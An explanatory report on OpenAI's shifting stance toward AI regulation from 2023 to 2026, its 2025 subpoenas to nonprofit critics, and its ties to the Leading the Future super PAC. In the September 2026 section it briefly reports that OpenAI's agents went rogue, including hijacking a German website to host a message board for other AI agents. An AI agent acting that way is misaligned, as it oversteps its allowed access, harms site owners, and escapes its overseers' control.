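# OpenAI's changing position on AI regulation, and its critics

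## What did OpenAI ask governments for, and how did that change from 2023 to 2026?

OpenAI is a San Francisco company that has developed artificial intelligence since 2015. It released its best-known product, the chatbot ChatGPT, in November 2022. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has testified for the company at two major Senate hearings on AI. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, runs its dealings with governments.

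Altman and Lehane have both asked for government action on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which a handful of well-funded companies build, but their proposals have varied a great deal. Altman proposed licences in 2023, Lehane proposed a voluntary scheme and relief from state laws in 2025, and in September 2026 Lehane called for mandatory national rules. Critics, some of them former employees, say that OpenAI supports regulation in general but opposes it once there is a specific bill. OpenAI has answered that frontier rules belong at the federal level and, more recently, that its view of particular bills changed as its models improved.

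### A scale of rules

"Regulation" can mean a promise or a permit. Four kinds of rule matter for comparing OpenAI's requests, from weakest to strongest:

1. Voluntary commitment: a company promises to test its models or share information, and may drop the promise without penalty.
2. Disclosure law: a company must publish its safety plans and report serious incidents, but decides for itself whether a model is safe enough to release.
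3. Independent assessment: a qualified outside body must test the model or audit the company's safety practices. A bad result does not stop a release unless the law makes it do so.
4. Government approval before release: a company needs a permit, usually called a licence, before it may build or release a model above some threshold. The government can refuse the permit or take it back.

The last three are binding rules, meaning legal duties backed by penalties. Any of the four can come with preemption, which means that a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. With preemption, developers would be under tight control if the federal rule were a licence but under almost none if it were a voluntary scheme, so a request for "federal rules, not state rules" is hard to judge without knowing what the federal rule would be. Liability, meaning who pays after a harm, is also separate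 from the scale, because a law can raise or lower it without requiring any tests.

| Date | Forum | Request | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2022 | White paper for EU officials | Do not class general-purpose systems as "high risk" by default | Fewer binding duties |
| May 2023 | US Senate | An agency to license models above a capability threshold | Government approval |
| Aug 2024 | Letter to a California senator | Drop SB 1047; regulate frontier models federally | Federal rules, strength unstated |
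| March 2025 | Submission to the White House | Federal partnership, with preemption of state frontier rules | Voluntary |
| May 2025 | US Senate | No heavy prior approval; rules that do not slow companies down | Unstated |
| Spring 2026 | Illinois legislature | A limit on developers' liability (SB 3444), then the stricter SB 315 | Off the scale, then disclosure law |
| June 2026 | Policy agenda | Compulsory federal testing; preemption once a federal framework exists | Independent assessment |
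| 9 Sept 2026 | Company post | Mandatory national rules; four California bills | Independent assessment |
| 15 Sept 2026 | Roundtable with lawmakers | Audit mandate in the FRONTIER Act | Independent assessment |

### Washington and Brussels, 2022–2023

When Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, he made three versions of his request, which differed in strength. In his written testimony, he urged the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" above a "crucial threshold of capabilities", together with internal and external testing before release (Altman 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). Registration is much weaker than licensing, because a company that registers a model informs the government without asking its permission. In his opening statement, Altman spoke of licensing and testing (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). He gave the firmest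 version in reply to Senator John Kennedy, saying he would create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to withdraw licences (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*).

That was the strictest option on the scale. IBM, the other company testifying, wanted less, and its representative Christina Montgomery asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Six days later, in a statement quoted by the law firm Pillsbury, OpenAI also called for an "international authority" that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict the deployment of AI above a capability threshold.

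In June 2023 TIME published documents on OpenAI's lobbying over the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which it had obtained from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests (Perrigo 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). The Act, then still a draft, imposed strict duties of transparency, traceability and human oversight on "high risk" systems. In a seven-page white paper of September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, a precursor of ChatGPT, was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The company recommended scrapping an amendment that would have classed systems as high risk if they produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. It also sought exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions, and the freedom to make safety updates without a long official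 review.

The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment and gave "foundation models", a new category for powerful general systems, a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital-rights group, read the white paper as a plea to "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that the draft had since changed a great deal. It is hard to tell how much OpenAI influenced the result, since Microsoft and Google had lobbied for the same thing.

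The white paper alone does not show that OpenAI's lobbying differed from its public statements from the start. OpenAI sent it eight months before the Senate hearing, before ChatGPT existed, and it dealt with GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2. The licence Altman proposed was for models above a threshold he left undefined. A company can want light duties for its present tools and heavy ones for later, more dangerous systems without contradicting itself.

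In May 2023, the month of his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, of which he had "a lot" of criticisms. He soon withdrew the warning, but he had still objected to a law that was well advanced, while the licence he endorsed had not been drafted. A Commission source also told Perrigo that OpenAI's staff, at their first meeting with officials in June 2022, never explained what good regulation would look like. Early on, then, OpenAI was more supportive of rules for future models than of rules for products already on the market.

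### California's SB 1047

The first big American test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by state senator Scott Wiener that addressed catastrophic harm from frontier models. Developers would have had to be able to shut their systems down, take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophe and send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. Those that failed to do so would have risked lawsuits and civil penalties. The bill would also have required them to publish a safety protocol and protected whistleblowers. It did not require a permit to release a model, and in that respect it was less strict than what Altman had proposed to the Senate.

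OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. In a letter of 21 August 2024, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate chemical, biological and nuclear risks because they were matters of national security and federal agencies had the expertise (OpenAI, 2024). He wrote that states would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists, that "a patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation, and that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. He left narrower subjects, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, to the states.

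Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". Wiener was nearly right. Kwon objected to enforcement by the attorney general and a proposed Board of Frontier Models because these were state bodies, but he did not object to the precautions the bill required of developers.

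As a federal alternative, Kwon listed three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported, none of which, as he described them, put a duty on frontier developers. One backed the US AI Safety Institute, the federal testing body that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), one widened access to research resources, and one addressed AI education. He also praised the voluntary safety commitments that the White House had secured from leading companies.

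Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders of the technical staff and Daniel Kokotajlo of the policy staff, replied to Kwon the next day. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) told California's leaders that they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely. They wrote of Altman, "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it." Against Kwon's case for federal rules, they argued that the federal proposals did not protect whistleblowers and would not stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They added that Congress had shown no will to pass meaningful rules, and could preempt California's if it ever did. They answered the warning of an exodus from California by pointing out that OpenAI had also talked of leaving Europe, and had stayed. They thought its rival Anthropic had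 set a better example by asking for amendments and then judging the bill probably beneficial on balance.

OpenAI responded that Saunders and Kokotajlo had misdescribed its position. It had a point, since Kwon had endorsed federal regulation in the letter they attacked. But a preference for federal rules does not answer one of their arguments. Developers, including OpenAI, had already promised most of what SB 1047 required, both to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. For a company that meant to keep those promises, the bill's main change would have been to make them enforceable in court. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

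### Relief from state laws, 2025

Six months later OpenAI changed the federal half of its argument. President Donald Trump had ordered officials to write an AI Action Plan, and on 13 March 2025 Lehane (2025) sent the White House the company's proposals, listing preemption first. Companies would work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" through a single office under the Commerce Department, perhaps a remade AI Safety Institute. They would let the government learn about their models' risks and abilities in return for classified threat intelligence, an easier route to government contracts and protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on frontier-model security. Lehane's example of such a rule was SB 1047, a bill that had already failed. He counted 781 AI bills before state legislatures that year and argued that they would burden American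 companies more than Chinese ones. He acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress.

On the scale, this plan is a voluntary commitment with preemption attached. Kwon had asked California to defer to federal regulation, whereas Lehane asked the federal government to preempt state rules and offered a federal programme that any company could decline. OpenAI's public summary (2025) presented the plan as a way to secure the "freedom to innovate". Fortune (2025) observed that Altman had "begged for AI regulation many times over the years, but times have changed".

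Lehane did not deny it. In Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era*, he described a "pretty significant vibe shift" around the world and suggested that the biggest risk might be missing the opportunity. He thought state legislators were treating AI like social media when it was closer to electricity.

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee. The hearing was about winning a race with China, and the senators were mostly friendly, according to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*. One word he used there, "disastrous", is still quoted. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, summarised him as applying it to requiring developers to vet their systems before release, but the exchange was narrower. In Coconote's machine transcript, he was asked how harmful it would be to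 follow the EU and create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process run by government. Altman was rejecting a requirement for government permission, and the exchange did not cover a duty on companies to test their own models.

Even on the narrower reading, Altman had reversed himself, because a licence to develop and release a model is a form of prior approval. The word "heavy-handed" could mean that he still favoured a light licence, but his other answers make that less plausible. Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology should set AI standards, a much milder step, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He did endorse "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was simply representing his business and fitting in with the mood in Washington.

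The company accepted some binding regulation that year. In August it announced that it would sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, a law it had once lobbied to narrow. It then cited the code in a letter asking Newsom to align California's frontier rules with standards elsewhere (OpenAI, 2025). At the time, legislators were debating SB 53, a bill on transparency about frontier-model safety that became law that autumn. OpenAI's conduct in the campaign over the bill, including its subpoenas to critics, led to a separate dispute.

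### Illinois and the June agenda, 2026

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, with ideas ranging from public wealth funds to a shorter working week. The harshest critic quoted in Fortune's article on the paper, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026), was Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment. He argued that changes on that scale need hard political work, and that without it the paper was "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Fortune's headline attributed the phrase to "critics", but only Leicht used it in the article, and the others were milder. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group often at odds with OpenAI, called the paper a real improvement and liked its suggestions on auditing and incident reporting. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, had heard most of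 the ideas in 2023 and 2024 and said the paper lacked a mechanism for carrying them out.

The bills OpenAI backed that spring were some evidence for Leicht's view. In Illinois it supported SB 3444, which would have limited developers' liability, and employees objected. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting with Lehane in May at which staff raised the company's links to Leading the Future, an industry super PAC. They had also complained about some of OpenAI's own policy actions. Within weeks the company dropped the liability bill and endorsed SB 315, which Transformer calls much stronger. The timing suggests the staff had some influence, though OpenAI may have had other reasons.

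OpenAI then made SB 315 part of a new strategy. Its policy agenda of 3 June (OpenAI, 2026) grouped the bill with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a law on safety and incident reporting by large AI developers, and praised their public reporting, whistleblower protections and enforceable penalties. Lehane calls the strategy "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws, these become a national baseline in practice, and Congress eventually adopts it. In 2025 he had treated the large number of state bills as the reason for preemption, but he now treated state laws as a route to a federal law, provided they were similar to each other.

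OpenAI's June agenda still supports overriding state laws on frontier safety, but only "with a comprehensive federal framework in place" that would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models. In March 2025, OpenAI had proposed overriding state laws in favour of a voluntary programme. Compulsory testing is far better for anyone who wants developers to have some legal duty.

### Mandatory rules, September 2026

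OpenAI's requests grew through the late summer. Fortune's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026) appeared on 25 August, and three days later OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1119, a bill on children's use of companion chatbots. The largest request came on 9 September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and urged Congress to pass it before adjourning. He wanted common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. The requirements would apply to the few frontier laboratories and exempt start-ups and researchers.

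In the same post, Lehane endorsed four California bills: SB 813, AB 1405, SB 1119 and AB 1864. SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent assessors, AB 1405 regulates AI auditors, and AB 1864 requires suppliers of synthetic genes to follow federal screening standards. All four had already passed the legislature, and Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the day the post appeared (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, Reuters). As Lehane described them, those two bills create and regulate a profession of assessors but don't require frontier developers to hire one. He preferred that Congress impose that requirement.

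Lehane explained that OpenAI had reconsidered some bills it had not previously endorsed "in light of the recent jump in capabilities we have seen". Capabilities had indeed jumped. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "critical" for cyber capability, and Lehane wrote that AI agents could now do some research tasks that take skilled people several days. But this jump cannot fully explain the change, because OpenAI had changed sides in Illinois and published its June agenda months before Astra's release, although it may have known what was coming.

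Shah linked the announcement to recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents had gone rogue. In one, agents hijacked a German website and turned it into a message board for other AI agents. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, argued that public fear of AI had made it untenable for technology executives to oppose every rule, so their next best move was "to place yourself in the driver's seat". Her account fits OpenAI's preference for rules it has helped to shape, but it does not by itself show that the rules are weak. The ones OpenAI supported in September were stricter than anything it had sought since 2023.

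On 15 September Lehane told lawmakers in Washington that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan bill that would make the largest AI companies submit their models to independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the company's first support for a federal mandate of that kind. That is true of support for an actual bill, but Altman's written testimony in 2023 had already included the idea of external testing before release.

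### A licence, then and now

Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) is a fair headline compared with OpenAI's position in March 2025. OpenAI had returned to most of what it asked for in May 2023, except licensing. Altman had proposed an agency that could refuse a developer a licence or revoke it later. Lehane's post asked for tests, audits and reports, but not licences.

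Lehane wrote that governments should set shared safety bars for "when and how development should slow or stop". This goes further than Altman's 2023 testimony, which was not as explicit about halting development. But Lehane did not say who could order a company to stop, and for OpenAI's own models he pointed to the company's internal preparedness framework.

The US government already reviews some models before release. The Trump administration has a voluntary review that can give officials access for up to 30 days, and Astra went through it. Altman said "we of course did it" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Officials can't block a release under a voluntary review, as a licensing agency could have.

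Lehane gave no reason for leaving out the licence, but he insisted that federal rules should not entrench incumbents. Axios notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are already accused of backing regulation that would hold back smaller competitors. A licence would be more open to that accusation than an audit. Altman blamed Congress for the lost years, saying of his 2023 appearance, "I thought at that time that Congress was going to do something." He did not mention that he returned in 2025 and told senators that even a set of federal standards was unnecessary.

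## Were OpenAI's 2025 subpoenas to its critics ordinary discovery or intimidation?

In August 2025, while California's legislators were debating SB 53, OpenAI's lawyers began serving subpoenas on nonprofits that had criticised the company. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or testify. OpenAI issued these in its lawsuit with Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI. Most of what the lawyers demanded from one nonprofit, Encode, concerned Musk, and OpenAI had some reason to ask. But they also demanded everything Encode had on SB 53, and OpenAI has not convincingly explained how that related to Musk. It is harder to establish whether anyone at the company meant to frighten its critics.

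### SB 53 and the letter to Newsom

Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after his earlier bill, SB 1047, was vetoed, and Newsom approved it on 29 September 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Goldman's *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) summarises the law as requiring certain frontier developers to publish a safety framework, issue a transparency report when they release or substantially modify a model, report critical safety incidents to the state and share their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law also protects whistleblowers. Encode, a group with three full-time employees, was among the bill's key supporters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

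OpenAI's main intervention was a letter to Newsom dated 11 August. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) did not name SB 53. He asked California to treat frontier developers as "compliant with its state requirements" if they either signed the EU's code of practice or entered a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency. OpenAI would have qualified on both grounds, because it had just promised to sign the code and had already committed to letting CAISI, the federal testing body, evaluate its models.

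Lehane argued that duplicate rules waste effort and that federal bodies can run tests a state cannot, because some tests need sensitive information and national security expertise. That is a fair argument about testing, but SB 53 is mostly about disclosure. Lehane pointed out that the EU code resembled what California was considering. But the federal agreement, as he described it, covered evaluations of models' national-security-related capabilities, and a company could complete all of them without publishing a safety framework or protecting a whistleblower.

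Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, called OpenAI's SB 53 letter an attempt to gut the bill. Jason Kwon, who had signed the company's letter against SB 1047, later wrote that OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" and had only commented on harmonising it with other standards. Kwon is right that the SB 53 letter did not ask for a veto. But if Newsom had accepted its proposal, the law would have placed few if any new duties on OpenAI, so Calvin's description is closer to the practical effect.

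### How Musk's lawsuit reached outsiders

Musk had sued to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a more conventional for-profit company. In an American lawsuit, each side gathers evidence before trial, in a stage called discovery, and may subpoena people who are not parties to the case. A recipient can object in writing, and the side that wants the documents must then ask a judge to enforce the subpoena.

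OpenAI had two reasons to look beyond Musk. First, in April 2025 it filed counterclaims accusing him of a campaign of harassment (OpenAI, 2025), and in August Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that he had to face them (Malay Mail, 2025). Proof that Musk was paying other people to attack the company could support those claims. Second, Musk had led a $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI in February. Quartz quotes an order of 9 July that allowed discovery about the bid because the bid might be inconsistent with Musk's case.

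The suspicion that Musk was recruiting allies had some basis. According to Fortune (2026), court filings from August showed that he had approached Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, about financing a takeover of OpenAI, although neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed on. The filings did not show Musk funding advocacy groups.

Encode had involved itself in the case by filing an amicus brief, a submission from an outsider offering to advise the court, in support of some of Musk's arguments. Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, argued that this did not make Encode a party to the case, and that companies very rarely subpoena nonprofits for filing such briefs. Delaware's attorney general had also filed an amicus brief. Page disclosed that he had worked with several of the subpoenaed groups on a letter opposing the restructuring.

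### Seven nonprofits

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI issued two subpoenas in early August, one to Encode and one to Calvin personally. A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. On 19 August a process server knocked at the Oklahoma home of Tyler Johnston, founder and sole employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. Johnston was in California that evening, although Landymore later described OpenAI turning up at his doorstep to his alarm. Johnston learned of the visit by text from his roommate and received the two 15-page subpoenas by email.

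OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits by 20 October 2025, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, an article in The Verge (Field, 2025). Three people connected with them also received subpoenas personally: Calvin, Johnston and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

| Recipient | Its quarrel with OpenAI | Reported demands beyond links to Musk |
|---|---|---|
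| Encode | Worked on SB 53; opposed the restructuring | All funders; OpenAI's governance; SB 53 |
| The Midas Project | Published *The OpenAI Files*; organised an open letter | All funders; OpenAI's governance and investors |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Opposed the restructuring | All funders; governance; SB 1047; AB 501, a bill that might have barred the restructuring |
| Ekō | Campaigned to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission | All funders; governance |
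| San Francisco Foundation | Sought independent oversight of OpenAI's charitable assets | Anything on OpenAI's structure or governance |
| Future of Life Institute | Campaigns on large-scale risks from AI | "Quite broad", according to its executive director |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | Opposed the restructuring | Not itemised |

The San Francisco Standard broke the story in September, when the demands seemed to be about Musk and Zuckerberg. Calvin said the documents OpenAI wanted did not exist. The Decoder quoted Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, as telling the Standard that the critics "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* treated the company's theory about their funding as a delusion.

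Calvin held back the rest until Newsom had signed SB 53, because he did not want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from it. On 10 October he wrote on X that OpenAI had also asked for his private communications about the bill, including those with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. He believed the company had used the Musk suit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

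### What the lawyers asked for

Kwon replied the same day that Encode had sided with Musk without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation" and posted the full list of requests so that people could judge for themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz transcribed all nine requests in *OpenAI #15*, a long and hostile commentary.

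Six of the requests support Kwon. They cover any role Musk had in founding Encode, any coordination with him, Meta or the Future of Life Institute over OpenAI, any communications with them about the company, any money from him, any part he played in an open letter to OpenAI, and the takeover bid. Mowshowitz thought several of these were too broad but did not fault OpenAI for asking about Musk's donations.

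The other three requests had no such limit. Request 5 covered the name of every funder of Encode, with amounts and dates. Request 6 covered all documents about OpenAI's governance and any change to it. Request 7 covered "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", including any involvement by Musk.

Kwon defended the wording in a second post, writing that lawyers on both sides normally start with "all" and negotiate down, and that critics were ignoring the hundreds of other words that made the real concern clear. This explains the word "all", but request 7 also says "including", which makes Musk's involvement only one example of what Encode had to produce. If the lawyers had cared only about Musk, they could have asked only for documents on his involvement in SB 53, much as they did for the open letter in request 8.

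The promised narrowing also doesn't seem to have happened. Calvin says Encode sent a written objection and OpenAI never answered it. Kwon says the lawyers' exchanges were civil, and that Encode's counsel denied having some of the material and refused to respond about the rest. He doesn't mention any offer to drop or narrow request 7.

Kwon's first post also weakens his claim that the subpoena was "not about opposition to regulation or SB53", because he wrote there that OpenAI had long been asking who funded Encode's efforts on both the lawsuit and SB 53. Page points out that a company has no general legal right to find out who pays for a campaign to regulate it, though it may well be curious. OpenAI's counterclaims entitled it to ask narrow, well-founded questions about Musk. Page also notes that Encode's brief already contained funding information.

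The case for the other subpoenas is even weaker. Page knew of three recipients that had filed no brief in the Musk case: The Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Kwon explained that several groups had backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring, which he said raised questions about funding and coordination. But many people opposed the restructuring for their own reasons. Kwon also pointed out that Johnston's subpoena did not mention SB 53, but it covered all of his group's funders and any documents on OpenAI's governance.

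### Evidence of intent

Service at home is poor evidence of intimidation. Kwon said that the law firm had used its standard vendor, that deputies often work part-time as process servers, and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Musk's side was no gentler: his process servers and investigators tried 11 times to serve a former OpenAI executive in person before a judge let them use FedEx, according to Eslinger (2025), in *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'*.

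The timing looks worse for OpenAI. Encode received its subpoena within days of Lehane's letter to Newsom, the same month the industry super PAC Leading the Future launched, and with weeks of lobbying on SB 53 still to come. But the lawsuit could also explain the timing, because the July order on Musk's bid had just opened the way to more discovery. The choice of recipients also suggests that SB 53 was not the main target. The groups shared an opposition to the restructuring, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware were then reviewing. Johnston suspected that OpenAI wanted either to map its opponents or to overwhelm them with paperwork while those officials decided.

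Goldman reported that The Standard found OpenAI had offered little evidence that Musk was behind the nonprofits. Calvin says Musk doesn't fund Encode and has never spoken to it. Johnston pointed out that The Midas Project's tax filing showed less than $75,000 in income the previous year. The San Francisco Foundation received a subpoena even though it had told OpenAI's representatives months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. Kwon wrote that most of the company's questions "still haven't been answered", so the subpoenas to Encode do not seem to have turned up a link to Musk.

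The demands were costly, whatever OpenAI intended. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston told Field that every insurer he then approached for legal cover turned him down, and that at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, found it "really hard" to see how the funding questions were relevant to the lawsuit and said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

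The subpoenas raised worries about privacy as well as money. *The OpenAI Files* drew on confidential conversations with former employees. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raised a similar concern, saying that OpenAI was asking to see private messages about SB 53, a whistleblower bill, some of them from its own former staff.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so was possibly a risk to his career. He thought Musk was "certainly out to get us" but warned the company against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Helen Toner, a former board member, accused OpenAI of "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work. Their reactions are not independent evidence of a plan, since neither claimed inside knowledge of how the lawyers chose their targets. Steven Adler, a former employee, suspected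 that almost nobody at the company knew.

The journalist Timothy Lee suggested a less sinister explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Lee had covered such cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving this way. Mowshowitz found his theory plausible until Kwon responded. An apology would have been consistent with the theory, but Kwon defended the requests twice. By defending them, he made OpenAI's leadership responsible for their scope after the fact, but his posts don't show that anyone planned the requests as a threat.

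### How the subpoenas ended

Encode handed over nothing, and Goldman reported that OpenAI had not responded to Encode's refusal as of 10 October. "Discovery is now closed, and that's that," Kwon wrote. The accounts published that month mention no ruling on whether the nonprofits had to comply, and a judge would not have ruled unless a party brought the dispute to court.

In August a judge issued the rebuke that critics often cite, saying the court was reconsidering its permission for discovery on Musk's bid, "having seen the scope of the discovery" that OpenAI was trying to "drive through this opening". OpenAI's lawyers had told the court that their requests about the bid were targeted and would "span weeks, not years". Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reported on 29 August that a magistrate judge had then ruled that discovery on the bid, and on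 any part Meta played in it, would have to wait. The ruling undercut request 9 of the subpoena to Encode, which concerned the same bid, but it did not settle whether OpenAI could ask about SB 53.

OpenAI completed its restructuring that October. It later endorsed SB 53, and by August 2026 it was asking California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A jury has since found against Musk. OpenAI reports the verdict on a web page about the dispute and accuses him there of running a smear campaign through intermediaries and using the legal system to harass it. The page does not mention the nonprofits.

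## How closely is OpenAI tied to the super PAC Leading the Future?

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a network of political groups that backs candidates for Congress who favour light regulation of AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, have given a third of the main committee's money, and OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, advised on setting up the network. OpenAI says it has never funded the network and does not direct it. Nothing in the election filings contradicts its claim about funding, but the company's public statement on the network did not mention Lehane's advice.

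### Structure and donors

The main committee is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It mainly funds two others: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes a Think Big advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and an American Mission advertisement promoting a Texan as a "MAGA warrior". Neither advertisement mentioned AI. Another committee, Building the Future, began advertising for supporters of data centres in October 2026. The network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which campaigns on issues and does not have to name its donors.

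The founders copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Fairshake built up a huge fund, punished candidates who wanted unwelcome rules and spent on allies in both parties. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, is also a Fairshake strategist and once worked for the Senate Democrat Chuck Schumer. The other, Zac Moffatt, runs a conservative consulting firm.

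At the launch, Vlasto and Moffatt promised to fight "a patchwork of regulation". They wanted a single national framework instead of differing state laws, as OpenAI did at the time. That March, the company had asked the White House to preempt state AI laws. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon* that OpenAI had also supported a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws, which the Senate rejected.

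Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists its donors for 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, gave $25 million in August, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each in September. The only other donor that year was the AI company Perplexity, which gave $100,000. Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave another $25 million in February 2026, bringing the firm and founders' total to $50 million. Some published figures are higher because the form lists the firm's first gift twice, once under its own name and again as half from each founder. Koltai's total of $125 million from these donors seems to count the same money twice.

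Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, the writer Molly White's running tally of filings, puts the main committee's receipts at $75.1 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network had announced over $140 million, counting its affiliates. That figure may include pledges, and nobody outside the network can check it because Build American AI's income is not public.

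### Money, advice and a text message

The Brockmans' $25 million is the best-documented tie. They gave it themselves, and Brockman has called it a personal gift. But he is OpenAI's president, and when they donated, the network's main aim was also OpenAI's policy.

Lehane's role is also certain, at least in outline, because OpenAI admits it. A spokeswoman told Transformer that he "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up last year" and has no current involvement. Lehane told Wired that he advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way". Transformer reports that he advised on the whole structure, including the partisan super PACs and Build American AI.

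In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had made no donations to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, that it "does not direct the activities of LTF, or have visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group speaks for it. These statements can be consistent with what OpenAI admits about Lehane, since they concern donations and its present ties to outside groups. The company also wrote that employees may advise political organisations in a personal capacity, which would cover Lehane, but it did not mention that he, its head of global affairs, had advised LTF.

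Another denial from around the same time is harder to defend. According to Transformer, an OpenAI spokesperson said that neither the super PAC nor its nonprofit had received "funding or any support" from the company. Lehane's advice was a form of support unless he gave it as a private citizen, though OpenAI pays him for work close to political strategy.

The evidence that Lehane did more than advise is thinner. Transformer reported that people in AI policy circles believed Lehane had picked Vlasto to co-lead the super PAC. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked, but that is weak confirmation. The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the technology industry, called the network Lehane's "brainchild". It pointed out that Vlasto had helped Lehane build Fairshake, which makes the rumour about Vlasto plausible but does not show who founded Leading the Future.

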